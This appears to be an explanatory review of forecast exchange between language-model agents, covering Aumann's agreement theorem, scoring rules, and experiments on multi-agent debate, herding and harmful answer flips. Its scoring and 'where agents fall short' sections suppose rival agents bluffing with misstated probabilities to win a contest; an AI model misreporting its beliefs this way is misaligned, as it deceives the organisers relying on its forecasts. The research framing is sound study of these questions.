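# Convergence, herding and persuasion when language-model agents exchange forecasts

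## What forecast exchange is and what ideal reasoners would do

In a forecast exchange, agents state probabilities for an event, see what the others stated, and may revise their own. Economists and statisticians began to work out the theory in the 1970s, with idealised people in mind. Researchers now run these exchanges between language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task with some freedom in how to do it.

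Suppose that two such agents, A and B, are about to meet in a contest with one winner, and an organiser first asks each for the probability that A will win. A answers 75%. B answers 20%, giving itself an 80% chance. The chances they give themselves add up to 155%. If both expect to win, both have reason to spend resources on a contest that at least one of them would do better to avoid or settle. Both may still have reasoned well, because each may have information about its own preparation that the other lacks. Such private evidence (information that one agent holds and the others do not) makes an exchange worth having. However, overconfident agents could give the same forecasts without any private evidence.

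### Scoring a forecast

One outcome cannot show that a forecast of 75% was wrong, but many forecasts and their outcomes can show whether an agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated agent gives 75%, about three quarters happen. Calibration alone is a low standard, because an agent that knows only that A wins half of its contests can meet it by saying 50% every time.

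Scores also reward knowledge of the particular case. The Brier score, which goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better on both. A's forecast of 75% earns a Brier score of (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if A wins and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if A loses. Here are the two scores side by side, with natural logarithms:

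| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If an event doesn't happen, the Brier score penalizes a 99% forecast less than twice as much as a 75% forecast, while log loss penalizes it more than three times as much. A 100% forecast that turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty under log loss. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

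Both scores are also proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Under the Brier score, an agent that believes p and states q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects uncertainty the agent can't avoid, and the second is the penalty for stating a probability other than p. If A believes 75% but states 90% to bluff B, its expected score worsens by only 0.0225, which A may well accept if the bluff wins the contest.

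The choice of score also affects what counts as agreement. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) describe two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². The squared difference between their forecasts is tiny, but the difference on a logarithmic measure is very large. The logarithmic measure is more useful to anyone deciding whether to buy insurance.

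### The agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved the central result, which is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing any private evidence, and a posterior is the result of updating the prior on that evidence with Bayes' rule. The theorem assumes that both people update correctly. For the posteriors to be common knowledge, both people must know them, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors face to face, and trust each other, meet this condition. They do not need to share or even describe their evidence.

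The proof starts with all the possible states of the world, which each agent's evidence sorts into cells. The agent knows which cell it is in but not which state within the cell. The smallest set of states that is common knowledge between A and B consists of whole cells of A's, and also of whole cells of B's. If it is common knowledge that A's estimate is q, then A's estimate is q in every one of A's cells in that set, so the probability of the event over the whole set is q. By the same argument, B's estimate is also the probability of the event over the whole set. Since A and B have the same prior, their estimates are equal.

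*Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey of the literature that followed Aumann, explains that two risk-neutral people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet against each other. A winner-takes-all contest at even stakes is such a bet. Contestants A and B may both expect to win before they talk, but if they are ideal reasoners with the same prior, they can't both still expect to win after each has openly said so.

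People tend to underrate the common knowledge condition, and Aumann gave a small example in which every other condition holds but the two agents still disagree. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event being forecast happens in states 1 and 4. A knows only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. B knows only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. If the true state is 1, A puts the probability of the event at 1/2 and B puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But B can't rule out state 3, where A wouldn't know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1. So both agents know both estimates, but the estimates aren't common knowledge, because B can't be sure that A knows B's.

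### Agreement by taking turns

Aumann's theorem describes where ideal reasoners end up and has little to tell about how they get there. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, supplied the route: the two simply announce their current probabilities back and forth, revising as they go. Forty years later Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, set the process out formally. It runs like this:

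1. The two agents share a prior over a finite list of states, and each knows how the other's evidence sorts those states.
2. The first agent announces its probability for the event.
3. The second agent works out in which states the first would have announced that number, and strikes every other state from its own list.
4. The second agent recomputes its probability from what is left and announces it.
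5. The first agent strikes states in the same way, and the turns continue until no announcement removes anything.

In the four-state case, A opens with 1/2. B learns nothing from this, because A would have announced 1/2 in any of the four states. B then announces 1/3. It would have announced 1 in state 4, so its announcement publicly rules out that state. A had already excluded state 4 and repeats 1/2. B does learn from this repetition, because if the true state were 3, A would now have been left with state 3 alone and would have announced 0. B therefore rules out state 3, is left with {1, 2}, and moves to 1/2, in agreement with A.

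The process must end because there are only finitely many states to rule out. When it ends, each agent can predict what the other will announce next, so the estimates are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem makes them equal. Before then, the estimates may not get any closer. The 1982 paper shows that for any number n, there is a case in which the two agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree on the next.

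The 2023 paper goes further, showing that two perfect Bayesians could produce any finite sequence of alternating probabilities, however erratic, given a suitable prior and division of the evidence. The only exception is a sequence in which one agent claims certainty and the other disagrees. In one of the paper's constructions, both agents stay at 1/4 for four announcements and then jump together to 3/4. An expert who never budges can also be rational, as can a pupil whose opinion wanders widely before settling on the expert's. The theorem shows only that a suitable prior and division of the evidence exist, and the ones it constructs are contrived. If the evidence is fixed and known, most sequences are ruled out. But a reader who sees only the probabilities can't tell reasoning from herding, which is moving towards what others say or do by more than the evidence behind it warrants.

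Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two agents with a common prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order 1/(δε²), regardless of how much the agents know. Agreeing to within ten percentage points with 90% probability therefore takes on the order of a thousand messages at worst. But Aaronson's procedure for imitating such agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion for the same tolerances, and he calls the procedure impractical.

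His paper also describes a property of ideal exchange that is easy to test for. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks 90%. If they are ideal reasoners, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. He might go to 85% or 95% because of things she doesn't know, but if she could predict whether he would end up above or below 90%, she should already have moved her own estimate that way. Discussions in which everyone shifts a few points towards the other side, and can foresee doing so, are not ideal exchanges.

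The same logic applies beyond conversations about probabilities. Frongillo and colleagues point out that expectation-sharing protocols resemble markets, where each trade reveals part of what the trader expects. But the logic does not cover every exchange of verdicts, because a bare decision may reveal too little of the evidence behind it for the other side to use. Bonanno and Nehring retell a counterexample with two detectives and three suspects, A, B and C. Under the police rule, a detective who can't exclude anyone arrests nobody, and one who can exclude a single suspect arrests the alphabetically first of the remaining two. Columbo has excluded C and plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans to arrest nobody. Columbo announces his plan, but he would have the same plan if he had excluded B instead of C, so Maigret still can't exclude anyone and keeps his own plan. They can repeat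 their plans indefinitely without agreeing.

### Three small cases

**(a) Opposed and independent evidence.** Suppose A and B, who put the chance that A wins at 75% and 20%, both started from even odds. A's evidence is three times as likely if A is going to win as if B is, and B's evidence is four times as likely if B is going to win as if A is. Suppose also that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, meaning that once you know who wins, seeing one tells you nothing more about the other. Bayes' rule then lets us multiply the odds. A's evidence alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that A wins, or 75%, and B's alone gives 1 to 4, or 20%. Together they give 3 × 1/4, or odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

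Ideal reasoners who know this set-up reach the pooled forecast in two announcements. A states 75%. B infers that A, starting from even odds, must have 3-to-1 evidence, multiplies those odds by its own 1 to 4, and states 43%. A divides out its own 3 to 1, recovers B's 1 to 4, and agrees. Averaging A's 75% with the 20% B would have forecast alone gives 47.5%, which is close to 43% only because their evidence points in opposite directions. If B's evidence had instead pointed the same way as A's, at 4 to 1, the pooled odds would be 12 to 1, or 92%, while the average would be 77.5%. When evidence agrees, the pooled forecast should often be more extreme than any individual forecast, which an average can never be.

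In the opposed case, an organiser who had only the outcomes of contests would need a great many of them to tell whether an exchange had pooled the evidence or just averaged the forecasts. If 3/7 is the right probability, stating 47.5% instead raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.002.

**(b) The same evidence twice.** Now both agents read the same scouting report, which favours A by 3 to 1, and both say 75%. An agent that treated the other's forecast as independent evidence would multiply 3 by 3, get 9 to 1, and announce 90%. The right answer is still 75%, because there is only one report. If each agent had read a separate, independent report of the same strength, both would also have said 75%, but the right answer would have been 90%.

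A forum review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, posted under the same title, shows how to update when people don't know how much their evidence overlaps. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads and say they are 90% confident that the coin is biased towards heads. Hearing each other's forecast should move them both to about 94%. If they had also told each other which flip they saw, they would have stayed at 90% if it was the same flip and moved to almost 99% if it wasn't. The 94% is a weighted average of those two answers, and it is the best estimate they can reach by exchanging only forecasts.

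A forecast also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people who consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely each toss it once. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange forecasts, both move to 1/2. But someone who had seen three heads and a tail would also say 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, each has some reason to trust their own forecast more, and they may need several rounds to agree.

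**(c) Evidence that is informative only when combined.** Agents A and B each see one of two fair coins and forecast whether the coins match. A sees heads, but B's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so A forecasts 50%. B forecasts 50% for the same reason. Their agreement is common knowledge, and every condition of Aumann's theorem holds. Exchanging more forecasts would not change either forecast, but either agent could settle the question by saying which side its coin shows.

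Frongillo and colleagues use the same structure and call such evidence complements, because each coin is uninformative alone but decisive once the other is known. Learning A's coin improves an outsider's Brier score by 0, while learning it after B's coin improves the score by 0.25, which makes it perfect. The 1982 paper describes discrepancies between the results of announcing forecasts and sharing evidence directly as rare, and shows that with probability 1 the announcements lead to the shared-evidence answer in one step. The forum review illustrates this with dice. If two people each roll a fair die and forecast whether the results match, both say one in six and learn nothing. If the dice are loaded very slightly, so that each face comes up at a different rate between 16.4% and 17.0%, each person's forecast reveals their roll. This is little reassurance, because the agents must compute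 and state their forecasts to a tenth of a percentage point, and rounding to whole percentages removes nearly all of the information. Contests are also not random draws from the space of possible problems. Who wins often depends on how one side's plan interacts with the other's, which is a more complicated version of the matching coins.

### Agreement, pooling and being right

Agents agree when their forecasts are equal. They have pooled their evidence when each gives the forecast that someone with all the agents' evidence would give. They are accurate when their forecasts match what happens. Much of the confusion about debate between agents comes from treating these three things as the same.

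Agents can agree without using any of their evidence. Aaronson remarks that two agents who ignored everything they knew and said 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message. Frongillo and colleagues show that agreement does bring the agents close to the pooled answer when, at every stage of the conversation, their pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning that learning one is worth less to somebody who already has the other. Case (b) is the extreme instance, where the second reading of the report is worth nothing. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) relates the value of agreement to a problem's communication complexity, the minimum number of bits that must be exchanged to solve it. Agreement retains a fair share of the achievable value when a few bits would be enough, but that share decays exponentially as the required number of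 bits increases.

Pooling information does not guarantee being right in a particular case. Bonanno and Nehring give an example in which two scientists consider seven possible laws of nature and a proposition that holds under four of them. Their shared prior gives the proposition a 75% probability, but it is false. Each runs a different experiment, and they report 12/14 (86%) and 15/21 (71%). Each then rules out the laws that are inconsistent with the other's report, and their new forecasts are 7/9 (78%) and 15/17 (88%). After one more exchange, both report 7/9. Neither has made a mistake, and they have used all the information from the two experiments, but their forecast is further from the truth than their prior was.

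Pooling does guarantee a better score on average. For reasoners whose prior is correct, the expected Brier score (where lower is better) of an agent's own forecast exceeds that of the pooled forecast by the mean squared gap between the two. The scientists drew an unlucky law, but the exchange helps on average across all seven laws, weighted by the prior. A single contest therefore shows very little, because a lucky guess can beat a sound forecast. Even when agents have pooled everything and give A a 43% chance of winning, A will win three times in seven.

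### Where language-model agents may fall short

Economists have disputed the common prior more than any other condition. Two copies of one language model plausibly start from much the same probabilities, but models from different developers may not, and nobody can inspect a model and extract its prior as a list of states with weights. Aumann thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if they simply differ by nature. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) analyses agents that begin with different priors and must construct a common one before the ordinary exchange can start. The theorem also holds when the shared prior is wrong, so two copies with the same mistaken assumptions will quickly agree on a wrong probability.

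To learn from a forecast, an agent also needs to know what the other agent could have seen. Aaronson notes that if neither agent knows which possible states the other's evidence can distinguish, messages between them are useless, because neither can tell which states a message rules out. A language-model agent that reads "75%" from a peer usually lacks this knowledge. It can ask for a rationale, the written reasons that an agent gives with its forecast, and in case (c) a rationale that mentions the coin would solve the problem. But a rationale can also sway a reader by being fluent or confident, regardless of the evidence.

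Even with the map, an agent has to reason backwards from a stated probability to the observations that would have produced it. The forum reviewer contrasts this with haggling, where one side bids 10%, the other bids 90%, and they meet somewhere in between. Haggling would also have brought A and B to agreement, but at 47.5%. A program trained on human conversation has been trained on a great deal of haggling and presumably little of this backward reasoning, though that is a guess about the training. When agents announce their forecasts one after another, failing to reason backwards can grow into an information cascade, in which each agent follows the earlier choices whatever its own evidence says.

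Rivals may not report their forecasts honestly, because bluffing may benefit them. Common knowledge requires that every agent has read every announcement, and that all of them can count on this. Strict common knowledge may be unattainable in practice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* cites several weaker, approximate versions that philosophers and economists have proposed for such cases. Aumann also conceded that people who respect each other's acumen may still keep their own views because they suspect each other of systematic errors. An agent that believes its rival is overconfident would be right to discount what the rival says, but the theorem would not apply to that agent.

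Exchange can still work under weaker conditions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the common prior and Bayesian reasoning and requires only conversation calibration. This means that when an agent says, for instance, 60% just after its partner has said 40%, the event should happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of numbers and every round. If both agents meet this condition over a long enough series of questions, then on all but a fraction δ of them they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and they end with a lower squared error than either began with. Bayesians with a correct prior meet the condition automatically, and the paper gives an efficient method for making any predictive model meet it approximately. The method needs a long run of questions with known outcomes, which a pair of agents facing one contest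 won't have. The guaranteed improvement may also leave the agents well short of the pooled answer. In the matching-coins game, for example, two players who always say 50% satisfy conversation calibration perfectly.

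## Testing whether agents learned or merely agreed

When two forecasts converge, an organiser can't tell from that alone whether either agent learned anything. If the question has a known answer, she can check whether an agent that changed its answer moved towards the truth. With a few hundred such questions, she can estimate how often that happens. Researchers have therefore done much of this work with exam questions rather than forecasts. They mostly study multi-agent debate, in which several language-model agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again over one or more rounds.

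### The standard debate protocol

Many later experiments copy the version that Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed:

1. Several copies of one language model answer the question separately.
2. Each copy receives the other copies' responses, including their reasoning, and a request to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
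3. The copies repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

Three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right. One agent alone got 67.0%, one agent that reviewed its own answer got 72.1%, and a majority vote of several agents got 69.0%. On school maths problems, debate had a smaller lead over the vote, 85% to 81%, with an uncertainty of nearly four points on each figure. In some cases the debate ended on the right answer even though every copy was wrong at first, so a vote on the first answers would have failed.

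The copies almost always ended up agreeing. Du and colleagues called them "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, which was an early hint that they otherwise agreed too readily.

### Accuracy against a vote

To show that agents benefit from reading each other's answers, a debate has to be more accurate than a majority vote among the same number of independent agents, not just a single agent, because voting alone can improve accuracy. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority will be right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), even though none of them has read another's answer. With five agents, the figure is 83.7%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where each agent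 is right only 40% of the time, since a majority of three is then right 35.2% of the time.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with debate using five agents on seven benchmarks. It tested nine variants of debate that differed in length and in who could read whom. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best debate variant 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Qwen's vote led on average because of the two mathematical tasks. On the other five benchmarks, the best debate variant beat it by one to three points. Gaps that small could easily be noise with 126 to 300 questions per benchmark, especially when the best of nine variants is chosen after seeing the results.

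The grading method can determine whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues used Du's team's method to extract answers from the models' text, debate beat the vote on school maths by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Who Convinced Whom?*, that the length limit Choi's team had set would cut off 28–50% of a newer Qwen model's responses before the final answer. Truncated answers count as wrong, so a limit like this penalises whichever procedure produces longer responses.

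The average of the agents' first forecasts is the natural counterpart of the vote in a forecast exchange. As in the earlier cases, this average can fall well short of what the combined evidence supports, so an exchange that can't beat it on the Brier score was not worth running.

### Harmful and beneficial flips

A net change in accuracy can conceal a lot of movement. A harmful flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after reading peers, and a beneficial flip is a change from wrong to right. Their effect on the average agent's accuracy is

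change in accuracy = (share initially wrong × beneficial flip rate) − (share initially right × harmful flip rate).

The net effect of flipped answers depends heavily on starting accuracy. If 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers flip, agents that start at 80% accuracy lose 6 percentage points, while agents that start at 37% gain 2.6. A raw count of flips will therefore tend to make debate look bad on easy questions and good on hard ones, even if the agents respond to peers in the same way on both.

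Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, counted how often agents changed their answers in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested ten combinations on 100 questions per task, repeated with five random seeds. On common-sense questions, two rounds of debate left all ten groups less accurate than their own initial vote, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, seven groups got worse, and the group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On school maths, six groups improved. The standard errors run from about one to four points, so some of the smaller changes may be noise, but the losses on common-sense questions are hard to dismiss.

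Among the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong (a harmful flip) than from wrong to right. Harmful flips were most likely when no other agent shared the agent's right answer, and became less likely as more peers shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases they increased.

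An ideal reasoner in the isolated agent's position would often flip too. If an agent is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two independent, equally accurate peers both disagree with it, the odds that its own answer is right are 7/3 × (3/7)² = 3/7, a probability of 30%. It should switch, although three in ten such switches will be harmful. The peers' disagreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may well do. If they always gave the same answer, they would count as one peer and the odds would be even. So a harmful flip is evidence of herding only when the agent gave its peers more weight than their independence and accuracy justified, which is impossible to tell from a single flip. However, Wynn's groups did worse than their own first votes, which ideal reasoners would not do on average.

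### Unanimous errors and the reflection control

When a lone dissenter with the right answer gives in, the group's vote doesn't change, because the majority was already wrong. But the organiser loses the warning that the disagreement gave her. Researchers can measure this loss by the share of questions on which all the agents give the same wrong answer.

None of these measures separates the effect of the peers from the effect of being asked twice. A reflection control does, by giving agents the same number of turns to reconsider without showing them their peers' answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much this control matters in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They gave 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents and studied 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. Starting from the same first answer, each agent then answered again in three separate runs,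 once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning. Agents changed 47% of their answers when they saw their peers' answers, but they also changed 37% when they reconsidered alone.

The wording of the request also affects how often agents change their answers. On another benchmark, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when simply asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A control with gentler wording than the debate will therefore exaggerate the influence of peers.

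Batra and colleagues designed their experiment around a comparison between debate and a control condition called reflection. They assembled 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and the handling of unsafe requests. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. Three copies of one model debated each question for three rounds. In the reflection runs, each copy received the same message without the other copies' responses. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small enough for the researchers to study their internal workings.

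| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (interval includes zero) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Debate raised accuracy by about one point in two of the three models and produced more unanimous errors in all three. Compared with reflection, the accuracy gains for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive. Llama was more accurate after debate than after reflection, largely because reconsidering alone had made it less accurate. The comparisons cover only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, and counting them as wrong would have put the vote at a disadvantage.

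### The effective number of forecasters

Three agents that tend to be wrong together are worth less than three independent ones. The effective number of forecasters is how many independent forecasters would carry as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. For N agents, with a correlation of r between the errors of any two,

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance v, the average of N independent errors has variance v/N. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the average has variance v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Setting this equal to v/n and solving for n gives the formula.

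Under the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)r), three agents at r = 0.7 are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.7) = 3/2.4 = 1.25 independent ones. Adding agents helps very little. Dividing the top and bottom by N gives 1/(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r), which approaches 1/r as N grows, so at r = 0.7 no number of agents can be worth more than 1.43 independent ones.

| Correlation r | 3 agents | 10 agents | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
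| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Batra and colleagues extended the debate to twelve rounds on 600 of their questions and calculated the effective number of independent agents from whether each agent was right or wrong. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones, which implies correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. After twelve rounds of reflection, three agents were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Restricting the analysis to initially contested questions matters because even agents that never communicate will be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones.

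An effective number near 1 can result from learning as well as from herding. Ideal reasoners who have pooled all their evidence give identical forecasts, so their effective number is exactly 1. They differ from a herd in that their shared forecast is much better than any of the forecasts they began with. Batra's agents lost nearly all of their independence, while the three-round debates improved accuracy by about a point over the vote. When the effective number is this low, an organiser should treat three agreeing agents at the end of a debate as close to one opinion, not as three confirmations.

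When forecasts are probabilities, agents' errors can be correlated even if the agents never communicate, because each error is the agent's forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50%, for example, have perfectly correlated errors. A more useful baseline than zero is the error correlation in the same agents' first forecasts or in a reflection run.

### Why debate may leave accuracy where it was

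Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate often fails to beat a vote. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds a matching ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. All the agents start with identical urns and read everyone's answers.

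Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones, so each of three agents has a 60% chance of being right. On average, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of their answers will be right, and the expected share of right balls after the round is (6 + 1.8)/(10 + 3) = 60%, the same as before. In general, if a share p of the urn's S balls are right and the agent sees N answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is (pS + pN)/(S + N) = p.

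A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. In any one debate, the share of right balls will move. It rises to 9/13, or 69%, if all three answers are right and falls to 6/13, or 46%, if none are. Gains and losses cancel out on average, so more rounds don't make an agent more likely to be right.

The theorem concerns each agent's accuracy, but the effect on the group's accuracy may be worse. Since all the agents add the same balls, their later answers become correlated. As an extreme case, suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, and discussion then turns them into exact copies. Each is still right 70% of the time, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 78.4% to 70%, so the organiser would have done better to take the vote before the discussion.

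The measurements fit the martingale model only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, and on most benchmarks it was, but Qwen agents' accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. The series starts at round 1, when Qwen agents averaged 54% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for a single agent answering alone. If round 1 comes after the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, arithmetic accuracy fell sharply before the flat stretch began, which the model doesn't predict.

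Several assumptions carry the result:

- **Every answer counts equally.** The agent adds one ball for a brilliant argument and one for a blunder.
- **The agent's belief matches the average belief of those it reads.** This holds when identical agents all read each other. It can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or a ring, though short debates in a ring stayed close to a martingale in practice. With different agents, individual beliefs can drift towards one another. The group's combined belief is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all the urns hold the same number of balls.
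- **Answers carry no news about the truth.** The agent updates on how agents like itself tend to answer. It never asks how likely it would be to see these answers if a particular option were correct.

The last assumption is the furthest from the ideal exchanges of Aumann and his successors. In the matching-coins case, when one agent says which side its coin shows, the other always goes from 50% to certainty. Exchanges of private evidence can therefore raise expected accuracy, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the debates described here, all the agents read the same question and none held evidence that the others lacked, so they could learn only from each other's reasoning.

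Even without private evidence, accuracy should rise if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. If agents add two balls to the urn above for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, the expected share of right balls rises from 60% to about 64% in one round. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that weighting answers by confidence raises accuracy in this way when confidence tracks correctness. They trained agents to state calibrated confidence and to use that of their peers. This training, combined with a more varied choice of first answers, beat both ordinary debate and the vote on six benchmarks. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents that critique what they have read before revising show the same upward drift, provided the critique favours the truth. Accuracy drifts down instead if the wrong agents are more confident.

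Choi and colleagues tested a variant of debate that used the answer key to freeze any agent as soon as it gave the right answer. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows how much there is to gain. After five rounds, Qwen's average over the seven benchmarks was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. Right answers were appearing during the debates, but the groups were failing to keep them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a different line of theory, which gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. The two proofs don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what agents do with a peer's message.

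### How helpful flips and shared errors fit together

The flip counts reported by Hao and colleagues look much more favorable to debate than the results above. Hao and colleagues excluded every case in which an agent had changed its answer when reconsidering alone. In 960 (29.3%) of the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers. Of these switches, 349 were beneficial, 295 were harmful and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

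An agent that is wrong can adopt the right answer only if a peer has given it, and in 49% of the stable cases that began wrong, no peer had. Hao's team therefore compared agents that began right with agents that began wrong but had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. This comparison included agents that had changed their answers on their own. Beneficial adoption exceeded harmful adoption by 8.75 percentage points when agents saw only answers, and by 8.33 points when they also saw reasoning.

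In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to construct the answers of four peers, with 250 cases in each condition:

| Correct peers out of four | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

An agent that could recognise a correct answer would do well with just one correct peer. These agents gained only 8.4 points from the first correct peer and another 47.2 from the second, roughly as expected if they mostly went by how many peers gave each answer.

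Counting heads is enough to produce beneficial flips and shared errors at the same time. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions on which three agents split two to one, with the majority right on 60 of them, and suppose the odd one out always gives in:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent's accuracy | 53.3% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60% | 60% |
| Unanimous wrong answers | 0 | 40 |

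There are 60 beneficial flips and 40 harmful ones, and the average agent has improved by almost seven points. The group's answers are the same as before, and the only other change is that the organiser now sees unanimous agreement on 40 wrong answers. Agents can therefore also depart from the martingale without reasoning better. They adopt the majority's answer outright instead of adding a ball for each answer, which raises each agent's accuracy only to that of the vote.

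The real data resemble this picture. In Batra and colleagues' study, 73–83% of the groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the answer that already had two supporters. In Hao's data, agents on the disputed questions were right 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. Yet the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time after either procedure. Compared with reflection, reading peers' reasoning made the group's answer right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, while using 57% more text. The two studies largely agree at the group level, since both of Hao's procedures beat the initial vote by 1.1 points, close to the 1.2 that Batra's team measured for two of its models.

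Hao's agents also had more room to improve by flipping their answers than Wynn's did. Only 37% of their first answers on the disputed questions were right, whereas many of Wynn's groups began with mostly right answers. Wynn's team had no reflection control, so some of the harmful flips it counted might have happened without peers.

These results may not generalise to other models. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o, all far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Behaviour also varies widely between models. When reconsidering alone on the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Beneficial flips were at least as common as harmful ones in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that Hao's team tried, but the difference was clearly larger than chance only in the main GPT-4o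 experiment. An organiser who wants to know how her own agents behave will have to run the vote and the reflection control on them.

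## Choosing the forecasters and dividing the evidence

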